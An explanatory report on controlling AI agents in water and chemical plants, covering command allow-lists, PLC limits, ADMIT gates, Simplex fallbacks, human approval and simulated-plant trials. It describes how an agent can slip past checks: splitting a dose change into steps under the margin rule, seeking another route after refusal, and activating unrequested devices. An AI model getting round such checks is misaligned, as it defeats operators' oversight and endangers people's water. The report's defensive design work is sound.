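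In *Testimony of Jeffrey L. McIntyre* (2014), the president of a water utility defended keeping a treatment plant running after a chemical spill. About 10,000 gallons of an industrial chemical leaked from a storage tank in Charleston, West Virginia, on January 9, 2014, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2018). The chemical flowed down the Elk River to the intake of the plant, which served about 300,000 people. The plant could not remove all of it, but the utility and the state health bureau kept the plant running and ordered customers not to use the water.

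McIntyre gave several reasons for keeping the plant running. Frozen pipes had burst, and people were leaving taps running to stop more from freezing, so stored water was low and falling even before the spill. With the plant off, the whole system would soon have lost pressure, leaving 300,000 people without working toilets and hydrants and sprinklers across nine counties without water. Nobody knew how long the chemical would keep coming. Refilling and disinfecting 1,900 miles of pipe would have taken more than a month. With the plant running, the utility began lifting the order after four days and finished after nine.

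McIntyre had an interest in defending the decision, and not everyone accepted it. The manager of a neighboring water district later testified that the utility had been producing less water than it could in the days before the spill (Associated Press, 2017). With more water in storage, he said, it could have closed the intake and let the worst of the chemical pass. McIntyre had told Congress that the plant was running at nearly full capacity. The two accounts conflict on how much the plant was producing, but in both, the choice depended on how much water was in storage when the chemical arrived. Dorsey (2014), another witness at the 2014 hearing, said that responders had not foreseen that the utility would be unable to shut down.

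In Tunbridge Wells, the treatment works shut down to protect water quality, and some people had no water for days. On December 3, the utility started pumping water that might not be fully disinfected, so that people could flush toilets and wash, and told 24,000 customers to boil it before drinking (South East Water, 2025).

The boil-water notice worked as a compromise because the water was chemically safe and boiling kills germs. Boiling would not have helped at Camelford, where the water was contaminated with aluminum sulfate. A notice also protects only people who hear it before they drink. If an agent had overridden Pembury's trips on November 29 to keep the taps running, and nobody had issued a notice, thousands of people could have drunk poorly disinfected water without knowing it. Shutting down was the right first response, and the failure was having no other source of water and no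 quick way to fix the works.

Shutting down works well for equipment that is dangerous only while it runs and that people can do without for a while. A pump that is overdosing sodium hydroxide should stop at once, and so should a conveyor with someone's sleeve caught in it. Shutting down works badly when the danger continues after the stop or when people need the service all the time, as with sewage pumps, the cooling on a hot chemical reactor and the pumps that keep a town's pipes under pressure. For these, designers should provide a reduced mode that can run for days, such as a second pump at half speed or a PLC with conservative fixed setpoints.

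A single waterworks contains both kinds of equipment, so one stopping rule for the whole site will be wrong for some of it. If chlorine dosing goes wrong, for example, the dosing pump should trip and treated water should stop flowing into storage, while the supply pumps keep drawing on the clean water already stored. In the earlier example, that gives staff perhaps 12 hours to fix the dosing.

When a plant runs in a reduced mode, people may get used to the poorer service. Virginia Department of Health investigators found that Richmond's staff had worked around flooding and broken equipment for so long that they saw this as normal. A reduced mode therefore needs a time limit and someone responsible for ending it.

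An agent should not choose between unsafe water and no water. In West Virginia, the utility made that decision jointly with public health officials, who could also warn the public. An agent also should not be able to switch off a trip because it judges that the service matters more. Adler and Klaes wrote in 2022 that machine-learning classifiers typically misclassified between one case in ten and one in a thousand. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the pair of ordinary sensors in the example above fails in only about six cases in 10,000, by a calculation anyone can check.

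If operators suspect the agent but hand-held tests and tank levels look normal, they can disconnect it, restore known setpoints and leave the plant running. This is much less disruptive than a shutdown, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Disconnecting the agent becomes disruptive if the plant has come to depend on it and nobody on shift remembers how to run the process without it.

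## What can catch an unsafe command before it reaches the plant?

A utility can put several layers of protection between an AI agent and a dosing pump: a short list of permitted commands, limits inside the programmable logic controller (PLC), checks on each proposed command, an operator's approval, and a separate safety instrumented system (SIS). Each layer misses some dangerous commands and can block commands the plant needs.

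### Limits on which commands exist

The simplest protection is to leave dangerous commands out of the agent's tools. The agent in *OperAItor* can change any of eight setpoints, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, request a few auxiliary operations such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It has no command to move a valve directly, retune a control loop or change a trip limit. Each plan can contain at most three commands. A waterworks could similarly limit its agent to changing the chlorine setpoint, changing the plant's flow, starting the standby dosing pump and calling the operator.

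Software outside the agent has to enforce the list, because an instruction alone may not restrain an agent, as the deleted database showed. Vyas and colleagues recommend that the language model only propose commands, in a fixed format, and that separate software decide whether to send them. That software can reject a pump name the model invented, but it will accept the name of the wrong pump if that pump exists.

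An agent can also make an unsafe change using only permitted commands, for example by taking a filter out of service without first reducing the flow. The designers could instead offer one command that reduces the flow and then takes the filter out of service.

A short list of permitted commands reduces availability when responding to a fault requires a command that isn't on it. If opening a bypass valve is the only way to keep water flowing and the agent isn't permitted to open it, the agent can only call someone, who may be an hour's drive away.

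### Range and rate limits in the PLC

A PLC can reject any value outside a fixed range, whoever sends it. In the units error described earlier, a maximum register value of 40, equal to 4 mg per liter, would have blocked the agent's value of 200. The limit belongs in the PLC because an agent with only an operator's rights cannot rewrite the PLC's code. The PLC should also report the rejection, because if it silently replaced 200 with 40, the agent would keep planning with the wrong dose.

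A rate limit caps how fast a value can change. In the worked overdose example, the tank passed 4 mg per liter after 34 minutes. If the PLC let the dose rise by only 0.5 mg per liter an hour, an agent that kept raising it would need almost eight hours to push the tank past 4 mg per liter. That would give staff most of a shift to notice, though the rate limit alone wouldn't prevent the overdose.

Both limits miss commands that are wrong only in context. A dose of 1 mg per liter is within range but may be far too low after a storm. The limits would also miss the earlier example, in which a higher pH weakened the chlorine without changing its reading. To catch that, the PLC would need a rule that links pH and chlorine residual, such as a higher minimum residual at higher pH.

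Tight limits can also keep the plant from responding to a real change. If dirt in the river water suddenly uses up 3 mg of chlorine per liter, a plant that needs 2 mg per liter to remain has to dose 5 mg per liter. A cap of 4 would block that dose. Under the rate limit above, raising the dose by 2 mg per liter would take four hours. Operators therefore need a way to exceed the agent's limits and a faster way to restore a known safe setting.

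### The ADMIT gates

A command check can take the plant's condition into account. ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) is a sequence of five checks that Misra and colleagues call gates. The agent must submit a structured record with each command, giving its evidence, the hazard it is addressing and the checks it has made. The chlorine examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Gate | What the command has to pass | A chlorine command that would fail |
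|---|---|---|
| T0, record | The record is complete, and its references match the plant's files | It names a dosing pump that the plant doesn't have |
| T1, evidence | The cited evidence is in a trusted log, is current and supports the command | It relies on a residual measured before the network failed |
| T2, hazard | The record identifies the hazard that matters for this decision | It lowers the dose to save chemicals and does not mention germs |
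| T3, authority and procedure | The agent may give this command in the plant's current mode, and the record covers the required steps | It changes the setpoint while the pump is in manual |
| T4, predicted consequence | A simulation shows no crossed limit and no large loss of safety margin | It raises the dose to 20 mg per liter |

In *OperAItor*, the platform compiles the T1 log from measurements, alarms and pump states, and links the entries cryptographically so that reviewers can detect later changes. The agent's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence, so the agent can't justify a command with something it made up. A false reading from a clogged analyzer would still enter the log, and T1 would catch the error only if the plant's rules required a second source, such as a hand-held test.

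T2 does not require a complete diagnosis. An agent that can't tell whether a pump or a sensor has failed may still pass if it proposes to hold the current settings, check a reading or call a person. T3 covers procedural steps as well as permission. Before a setpoint change, for instance, the procedure requires confirmation that the loop is in automatic and that someone or something has verified the measurement. If the plant's software can't confirm such a step, T3 tests only what the agent has written.

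A command has to pass every gate, because a strength at one cannot offset a failure at another. An overdose, for example, is unsafe even if the agent has the authority to order it. Misra and colleagues also calculate an overall score, but only for commands that have passed all the gates. Predicted consequences count for 30 percent of the score, authority and procedure for 20, usefulness for 20, and evidence and hazard for 15 each. If they scored every command, one that the agent had no authority to give could get full marks for everything else and reach 0.80, beating a permitted command that scored 0.75 on every measure.

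The gates are only as reliable as the rules and plant data they use. A command that follows an outdated procedure exactly will pass, even if it is no longer safe. The gates can also block a good command because the agent made a mistake in writing it up. In *OperAItor*, the agent gets up to four attempts at each decision, and if they all fail, the plant receives no new command. That is harmless when conditions are steady, but after a storm the plant may keep dosing too little coagulant because the agent listed two steps in the wrong order.

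### How far ahead should a check look?

T4 measures how close the process would come to a limit. For an upper limit, the margin m is

m = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

The margin is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. For a lower limit, the margin is (value − limit) divided by (normal value − limit). The check simulates the next 30 minutes with and without the command and finds the smallest margin in each run. It rejects the command if the process would cross a limit, or if the command would reduce the smallest margin by more than 0.2.

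The chlorine tank has a normal level of 2 mg per liter and an upper limit of 4. If the agent does nothing, the tank stays at 2 and the margin stays at 1. At a dose of 20 mg per liter, the tank would reach 3.78 after 30 minutes, which is still below the limit, but the margin would fall to (4 − 3.78)/(4 − 2), or 0.11. T4 rejects the command because the margin would drop by 0.89.

At a dose of 6 mg per liter, the tank would reach only 2.40 mg per liter in 30 minutes. The margin would fall by 0.198 to 0.802, so the command would pass. But if nobody changed the dose again, the tank would exceed 4 mg per liter after about 3.3 hours.

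The same check would let an agent stop chlorine dosing altogether. In 30 minutes, the chlorine level in the tank would fall from 2 to 1.80 mg per liter, reducing the margin above a lower limit of 0.2 by only 11%. After about 11 hours, the level would be below the legal minimum.

A longer look-ahead catches both commands but creates a different problem. This table gives the largest dose that would pass if the tank and the dose both started at 2 mg per liter.

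| Look-ahead | Largest dose that passes (mg per liter) |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6.0 |
| 1 hour | 4.1 |
| 2 hours | 3.2 |
| 4.8 hours | 2.6 |
| 24 hours | 2.4 |

In this simplified tank, a constant dose below 4 can never push the level above 4. A look-ahead of about 65 minutes would therefore suit the upper limit. It rejects every dose that would eventually push the level past the limit, and few others. A two-hour look-ahead would also reject a dose of 3.5, which the plant might need. The permitted loss of 0.2 has to change with the look-ahead. Over 24 hours, for example, the check could drop the margin rule and test only whether the tank crosses the limit, though forecasts of flow and water quality are less reliable over such a long period.

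The right look-ahead varies by plant, so thirty minutes is not a universal setting. Misra and colleagues write that each plant's profile should fix the look-ahead according to how fast the process moves and how long people need to detect a problem, intervene and recover. The agent cannot shorten it. A single plant may need several look-aheads because its faults can develop at different speeds. In *OperAItor*, most of the faults stop the simulated plant if left alone, some within minutes and others only after about three hours.

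An agent can also get past the margin rule by splitting a large change into steps. Suppose it raises the dose to 6, waits 30 minutes and then asks for 10. Doing nothing now means staying at 6, so the second command again reduces the margin by just under 0.2 and passes. The dose is then five times its normal value, and the tank exceeds 4 mg per liter a little over an hour later. To prevent this, the check could also limit the total change since an operator last approved the settings.

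### A search for the best action, and a second model as judge

ADMIT checks whether a command is acceptable, but a digital twin can also be used to find the best command available. The one in *OperAItor* copies the plant's current state and simulates each proposal for 30 minutes. It gives priority to a proposal that clears the fault, keeps the process acceptable for at least two minutes, and causes no crossed limits or new high-priority alarms. If no proposal meets these conditions, the software ranks the proposals and compares the best with doing nothing. Proposals that avoid a plant shutdown rank first, followed by those that delay it longest.

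The difference between T4 and the twin matters when every option is bad. Suppose a failing filter will force a waterworks to shut down in 10 minutes, and halving the flow would delay the shutdown to 25 minutes. T4 would reject the lower flow because the plant would still cross a limit within 30 minutes. Ranking the options with the twin could select the lower flow, giving staff another 15 minutes to start a standby filter. But the twin tests only a command's effects, not whether the agent is authorized to give it, so a plant could use T0 to T3 to remove forbidden commands and then use the twin to rank the rest.

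The twin in *OperAItor* is an exact copy of the simulated plant, but no real utility can have an exact copy of its own plant. If the chlorine tank is half full and the twin treats it as full, the twin predicts 2.40 mg per liter after 30 minutes at a dose of 6. The real tank reaches 2.75, which reduces the margin by 0.38, so T4 should have rejected the command.

In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) test each proposed change against the worst case over a range of possible machine properties. Their machine is a laboratory line that moves thin material between rollers. A waterworks could likewise simulate the tank at several water levels. That would catch more bad commands than simulating a single level, but it would also refuse some commands that are safe at the real level.

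Vyas and colleagues recommend comparing the live process with the prediction when a command takes a long time to have its full effect. In the half-full tank, a reading of 2.75 where the twin predicted 2.40 would be a reason to return to the old dose. They also point out that simulations are slower than rule-based checks, so an agent has time for fewer attempts. A specific reason for each refusal, such as which limit the process would cross and by how much, helps the agent find an acceptable command sooner.

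**A second language model** can review a command without a simulation. The judge in *OperAItor* is another call to the same model that proposed the command. It receives the readings, the diagnosis and written criteria, including whether the command addresses the fault, moves the process in the right direction and is proportionate. In principle, a judge could catch a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, it could read in a shift note that a technician is cleaning the analyzer.

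A second model used as a judge may also repeat the first model's mistake, much as two turbidity sensors can fail together when they share a sampling tube. If both models receive the same false chlorine reading, the judge may approve an overdose that the first model justifies well. The judge can also refuse a command that would have saved the plant. In some of the *OperAItor* trials, adding a judge led to more shutdowns than no check. A plant that uses a judge should not let its approval override a failed gate.

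### Simplex: a trusted controller in reserve

Something still has to run the plant after a command is refused, so the Simplex design keeps a fallback always ready. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as a software design for process control, then already 20 years old. It has a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them.

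In the chlorine example, the agent would be the complex controller. The trusted controller could be a PLC program that adjusts the pump to the flow to keep a fixed dose of 2 mg per liter. The program may waste some chlorine, but it keeps treating the water.

The decision module has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the states where recovery is possible the recovery region, which is smaller than the safe region. In the overflowing tank described earlier, the safe region ended at a level of 100 and the recovery region at 95.5.

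Engineers can set the switching point by taking the edge of the recovery region and subtracting the furthest the process could move before the next check, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains. In the chlorine tank, returning the dose to 2 makes the level fall at once, so the recovery region extends almost to the limit of 4. If the pump can dose at up to 20 mg per liter, the chlorine level can rise by as much as 3.75 mg per liter in an hour, or about 0.3 in five minutes. A module that checks every five minutes should therefore switch at 3.7. If its readings are also 15 minutes old, it should switch at 2.75, which leaves the agent a much narrower range to work in.

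The module also needs a rule for returning control to the agent. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the trusted controller to run long enough for the system to settle. Otherwise, an agent still relying on the same false reading could send the same command again, and control would switch back and forth.

It can be hard to prove in advance that even a simple controller is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks while the system runs. They demonstrate the method on simulated groups of robots and F-16 aircraft, not on process plants. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such designs can use a stored safe plan if a check does not finish in time. For a waterworks,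 that plan might be a set of conservative setpoints.

Simplex protects the plant only if the decision module and the trusted controller run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that a fault in the operating system can crash either one, so they should not share a computer with the agent. The module also needs accurate data on the state of the process. Even then, the trusted controller may be unable to undo what the agent has done. For example, a controller that only runs the chlorine pump cannot put a closed filter back into service.

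### How good a check is a person?

A person approving an agent's commands can make the same two mistakes as a trip sensor, missing a real problem or stopping something that was fine. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both for everyday computer tasks. In one group, 34 people supervised a simulated assistant and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages. The participants approved 40 percent of these unnecessary actions (96 of 238) and refused about 6 percent of the required ones.

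The study's participants were members of the public without a software background, dealing with email and travel, and nothing real was at stake. A trained operator who knows the plant may do much better. Still, the study is a reason to measure how well operators catch bad commands rather than assume they will.

Asking people for approval less often may not be enough. In Yan's second group, a model approved routine actions by itself, which reduced the requests from 18 to 10 per person. These participants approved 46 percent of the unnecessary actions, so the results don't show that fewer requests made people more careful.

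Operators can start approving an agent's requests out of habit. An agent that proposes a change every five minutes makes 96 requests in an eight-hour shift. Reviewing each for two minutes would take more than three hours. If nearly all the requests were sensible, the operator would have little reason to keep looking closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and computer files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of the reports the user had let the agent act without asking.

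In 31 reports, the approval request showed the command but not its effect. Few operators could quickly judge a request to write 200 to a register. A request that reads "Raise the chlorine dose from 2 to 20 mg per liter; the tank will pass 4 in 34 minutes" is much easier to refuse. Related steps, such as those for taking a filter out of service, can also go into one request so that the operator sees the whole plan.

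An approval request that arrives during a flood of alarms adds to operators' load when they are already busiest and most need to think. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handled faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, which set off a flood of alarms, people with prioritized alarms made fewer errors than people without them, but this was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, so it could be a chance result. AI advice helped people react and recover faster in two simpler scenarios but brought little measurable benefit in the alarm flood.

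There may not be time to wait for approval. A large chlorine tank might allow half an hour, but many of Abbas and colleagues' scenarios left only seconds, so protection that has to act that fast must be automatic. For slower decisions, designers have to choose what the system does when nobody answers. Sending the command anyway means acting without approval, while discarding it may leave the plant without a correction it needs. A safer choice is to switch to conservative setpoints and call a second person.

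After a refusal, an agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that kept trying different approaches after several refusals. At a waterworks, an agent refused permission to raise the chlorine dose might cut the plant's flow to give the chlorine more time to work, and drain the town's stored water. A refusal should therefore apply to the agent's goal as well as the command.

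CISA and ASD's ACSC argue for keeping people in the decision because operators bring context, catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies. Operators can also collect evidence that the agent doesn't have, for example by feeling a pump vibrate or testing the water by hand. An operator who has time to do this is a more independent check than a second model reading the same screen. The agencies also warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills people need to run a plant manually, though they don't measure how fast this happens. An operator who only clicks "approve" isn't practicing those skills, so regular shifts without the agent would be worth the lost efficiency.

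### An SIS that the agent cannot alter

The safety instrumented system has to work even if the wrong command has passed through every other layer. The agent should have no account on it and no network route to it. In *OperAItor*, the agent cannot change a trip limit or bypass an interlock. It may ask to reset some interlocks, but only after the process variable has returned to a safe value. For example, the reactor's heating shuts off at 348 kelvin and cannot restart until the temperature is below 345 kelvin.

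Sensor placement also affects how quickly a trip detects a dangerous dose. A chlorine trip just downstream of the dosing point could detect a dose of 20 mg per liter within minutes, but one at the outlet of the unmixed tank described earlier might take almost five hours.

A safety instrumented system (SIS) covers only the hazards its designers thought of. A trip that measures only chlorine will not activate if an agent doubles the flow, which halves the contact time. The equipment can also fail to respond. In one of the *OperAItor* faults, an interlock signals a gas vent to open fully, but the damaged vent reaches only 20 percent of its normal opening.

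Every trip also interrupts part of the plant, and an agent that relies on the SIS to catch its mistakes could cause enough trips to drain the town's storage. If a trip follows one of the agent's commands, operators should disconnect the agent and run the plant on known setpoints until they understand the cause.

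## How do agents and command checks perform in simulated plants?

*OperAItor* compares five ways of handling an agent's commands on one simulated plant, using the same faults each time. The plant makes acetone, but an agent at a waterworks would also have to keep the plant running when equipment fails, without making things worse.

### A simulated acetone plant with 20 faults

A heated reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. The liquid then flows to a distillation column, where the acetone evaporates, rises to a condenser and collects in a drum. One pump returns part of this liquid to the column, and another draws off the rest as product, about 4 metric tons an hour. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pairs of pumps, each with one pump on standby. Six of its 11 protective interlocks stop the whole plant. The other five each act on one piece of equipment, for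 example by turning off the reactor's heating.

No real plant matches the simulated one. Industrial plants run this reaction in a hot gas, but the researchers altered the chemistry to work in a cooler liquid.

Ten of the 20 scenarios have one fault, and ten have two or three. The faults include failed pumps, a stuck heater, a leaking drum, a pressure sensor that reads low, and a condenser that loses most of its cooling. Without an agent, 18 of the scenarios end in a plant stop. In those 18, the faults last at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped without an agent, so an agent can't succeed by waiting for a fault to clear.

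Each stop costs an assumed $20,000, of which $5,000 is for shutting down and $15,000 is for restarting. The 18 stops therefore account for $360,000 of the roughly $399,000 that the faults cost when no agent is present. The rest is mostly lost production. The savings thus depend mainly on how many stops are avoided. For instance, when GPT-5 nano ran without any check, it avoided 11 stops, worth $220,000, and saved $233,000 in total. Like the fixed reset cost in Le and Stadler's simulation, the assumed cost of a stop does not depend on how much water a town would have in storage.

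### What the checks changed

The researchers tested GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. All four are small language models, and much stronger ones now exist. Each model ran every scenario under five conditions: no check, a second call to the same model as judge, a digital twin, the ADMIT gates T0 to T3 (fixed rules), and those gates plus T4, which predicts the command's effect.

In the main series, the agent decided when trouble began and again only if a new high-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. In a separate series, GPT-5 nano could decide again every five minutes while the plant's monitoring software detected a fault. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, with the average time per decision in brackets.

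| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (21 s) | 7 (8 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (76 s) | 13 (138 s) |
| Model judge | 11 (29 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (66 s) | 15 (164 s) |
| Digital twin | 5 (167 s) | 7 (118 s) | 7 (336 s) | 7 (405 s) | 12 (109 s) |
| Gates T0 to T3 | 5 (42 s) | 5 (28 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (90 s) |
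| Gates T0 to T4 | 6 (143 s) | 7 (99 s) | 7 (398 s) | 7 (361 s) | 9 (191 s) |

In the main series, GPT-5 nano, Qwen and Mistral cut the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8 with a check in place. But all three had only 7 stops without a check, so most of the improvement came from having an agent that could respond to the fault, for example by starting a standby pump.

The count of plant stops is 7 in 13 of the 20 entries in the main series, probably because seven scenarios were very hard to save. Three involve the leaking drum and four the loss of condenser cooling. For the four cooling cases, the researchers searched through the single actions an agent could take, such as starting a pump, reducing the feed or changing a temperature setpoint, and found none that kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might still work, but otherwise the right response is to call a person or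 shut down in a controlled way. An agent gets no credit for either in the count of plant stops. A good check also can't lower the count much, because a capable model already saves most of the scenarios that can be saved.

The weakest model, Llama, benefited most from the fixed rules, which cut its stops from 13 to 7. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, Llama took no action when unchecked, but with gates T0 to T3 it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The improvement in those scenarios therefore didn't come from blocking bad commands. Filling in the record that the gates require, or getting feedback on a rejected record, may have led Llama to a useful command, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the rules.

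GPT-5 nano and Llama both had more stops when the prediction gate, T4, was added to T0 to T3, even though T4's simulation was an exact copy of the plant. T4 may have rejected commands that would only have delayed a stop, as in the example of the failing filter. The increase could also be chance, because the researchers ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

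Checks made more difference when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly. It had 9 stops without a check, 5 with the twin, 5 with gates T0 to T3, and 11 with the model judge. An agent that acts every five minutes has more chances to do harm, but this series also used a different method of diagnosis, which may account for some of the difference from the other series.

A drum leak from this series shows how the harm came about. The unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the control loop drew off more liquid, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began. With no agent, it would have run for about 36 minutes. The agent using the twin reduced the feed and raised a temperature setpoint, which left more liquid in the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

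In the other case, the reactor's hydrogen vent was slowly losing capacity. The unchecked agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. This kept the plant running past the point where it would have stopped without an agent, and the vent fault ended. But the changes had upset the balance between the reactor and the column, the drum ran low, and the plant stopped anyway. A test that measured only the reactor's pressure, or ended when the fault did, would have recorded a success.

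Neither more information nor a larger model reliably prevented such mistakes. The researchers gave GPT-5 nano extra material, such as an operating manual and process descriptions, for six scenarios it had failed, and also tried a larger model, GPT-5 mini. In several trials both models still proposed sending more liquid from the drum back to the column while the drum was draining. Yet GPT-5 mini was the best at diagnosis, ranking a true fault first in 18 of the 20 scenarios, compared with 15 for GPT-5 nano and 14 for a simple set of rules. This supports Misra and colleagues' warning that a correct diagnosis is weak evidence of a safe action.

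### Rejected commands and slow decisions

A check can reject many commands without catching many dangerous ones. In the repeated-decision series, the twin accepted the agent's first proposal in only 3 percent of decisions because it initially required a command that would fully restore the plant. It often then accepted one that would only help. The ADMIT gates more often rejected a proposal for mistakes in its record, so some of those commands may have been good.

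The researchers also gave the gates 20 deliberately unacceptable proposals, one for each scenario, and the gates blocked 12. Four of the blocked proposals would have bypassed a protective function, six involved venting or emergency cooling without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure. The researchers intended this as a demonstration of how the gates work, so 60 percent is not an estimate of how many bad commands the gates would catch in use.

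The simulation was paused while the agent and the check worked, so the results don't show the effect of a slow decision. The plant stops 414 seconds after the pump that returns liquid to the column fails. Mistral with the digital twin took an average of 405 seconds to decide. On a plant that kept running, that would leave 9 seconds to start the standby pump, even if the agent began work the moment the first pump failed. GPT-5 nano with gates T0 to T3 took 28 seconds, which would leave 386 seconds.

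Part of this delay comes from the researchers' equipment. Qwen, Mistral and Llama ran on a local graphics processor, where a single call took between 22 and 115 seconds. Faster hardware would shorten that. For GPT-5 nano with the twin, most of the time went on simulating the plant. A utility would therefore have to time the full sequence, including the simulation and any rejected attempts, and compare the total with how quickly its fastest fault develops.

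### Two smaller simulated processes

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested language-model agents on a simulated four-tank mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor, repeating each test ten times. The agents were told which fault had occurred, so the study did not test diagnosis. One agent chose a recovery plan, another chose the commands, and a simulation checked those commands before they took effect. If the agents could not find an acceptable plan within a fixed number of attempts, a conventional fallback took over, and the researchers counted the run as a failure even if the plant kept operating.

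| Process and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing: clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

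The mixing results add up to 50 of 50 for GPT-4.1-mini and 41 of 50 for GPT-4o-mini. The paper's totals are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, probably because they include ten runs without a fault.

On the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini always switched on the devices that the plan required, but with the weakened pump it also switched on devices that the plan did not call for, in 71 of 184 activations. A check that only confirms that every required step is present would have passed these commands. At a waterworks, an agent might similarly open a bypass correctly but also restart the pump it was meant to rest.

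Feedback after a rejected command helped only sometimes. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini always succeeded, typically after about two more attempts. GPT-4o-mini never recovered after the check rejected its first proposal. A system that allows more attempts therefore still needs a fallback, because a model that has misunderstood the problem may keep proposing variations of the same mistake.

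Runs took about 30 to 55 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a slow process but not for a pressure surge. When the cooling surface was fouled, the successful response was to reduce the feed, which kept the reactor running at lower output. But the simulation checked each plan against a fault the researchers had already modeled, and Vyas and colleagues note that it could not do this for a fault nobody had anticipated.

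### Trials on simulated water systems

The trials on water systems mostly test whether AI can run pumps or dose chlorine better than existing controls. They provide less evidence about what happens when equipment breaks or the agent gives a dangerous command.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, simulated a sewer network in eastern China that carries sewage and rainwater in the same pipes. The existing rule starts each of seven pumps when the water in a storage tank reaches a set level. The researchers instead gave control of the pumps to two language-model agents. One reads official weather warnings, and the other chooses pump commands using those warnings, sensor readings and operators' written experience. If a command comes at the wrong time or conflicts with the site's rules, the existing pump rule takes over.

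Across ten real storms, the agents cut the volume of flooding and sewer overflow by 69.1 to 90.6 percent. The total fell from about 1.17 million cubic meters to 264,000. The agents did this mainly by emptying storage before the rain arrived. The old rule reacts only to rising water, so part of the gain may come from using warnings. A simple rule that started the pumps when a warning came in might have achieved some of it.

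Tian and colleagues also compared the agents with model predictive control, a conventional method that simulates the next 30 minutes and searches for the best pump settings. This method did better than the agents in every storm, leaving 172,000 cubic meters of water in total. But the researchers gave it the state of the whole network and as much computing time as it needed, which no real utility could do. The agents used measurements from only 13 places. Their smallest improvement came in the storm that caused the most flooding under the old rule. In that storm, they left nearly twice as much water as model predictive control.

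The choice among four language models made no statistically detectable difference, but results changed when the researchers replaced phrases in the instructions with synonyms. Even the steadiest model's results varied by about 5 percent around the average. Small edits to an agent's instructions can therefore change how it controls the system, so an operator who makes them should test the agent again. All ten storms came with official warnings, so the trial doesn't show what the agents would do if a warning never arrived, or if they emptied storage for rain that never fell.

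**Pressure in a drinking water network.** *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model further from the equipment because the model might propose physically impossible commands or respond too slowly. The model reads descriptions of local events and forecasts how much water each area will need. A separate learned controller uses the forecast to set pump speeds and valve positions. The researchers tested this system on a standard simulated network with 92 demand points, three tanks and two water sources, and counted how often the pressure went above 100 psi or below 20 psi.

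| Controller | Too high | Too low | Energy (MWh per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's built-in rules | 93.5% | 3.1% | 30.0 |
| Learned controller alone | 19.6% | 17.7% | 3.0 |
| With a 2-hour forecast | 13.0% | 20.5% | 2.0 |
| With a 4-hour forecast | 10.6% | 19.1% | 1.3 |
| With a 6-hour forecast | 7.6% | 15.0% | 0.85 |

The built-in rules are a poor baseline because they kept the pressure too high almost all the time and used far more energy. The forecasts saved energy and brought the average pressure closer to its target. But low pressure was almost five times as common with the best forecast as under the built-in rules, and the shorter forecasts made it slightly more common than with no forecast. A utility that looked only at energy use and average pressure would miss this, so a trial needs to report results for each safety limit separately.

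In *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks, not language models, to dose chlorine at five stations in a simulated pipe network. These controllers read 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters every five minutes. The researchers evolved them over many generations, testing each on a fast neural-network imitation of the simulator and then the best on the simulator itself. The controllers outperformed one trained by a standard reinforcement learning method.

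The training rewarded low chlorine use, even concentrations, steady dosing and staying within chlorine limits. The reward did not include infection risk, which depends on random contamination events, so the researchers measured that only after training. The simulator allowed doses of up to 10,000 mg per liter, so it did not model the protection of a dosing pump too small to cause a serious overdose.

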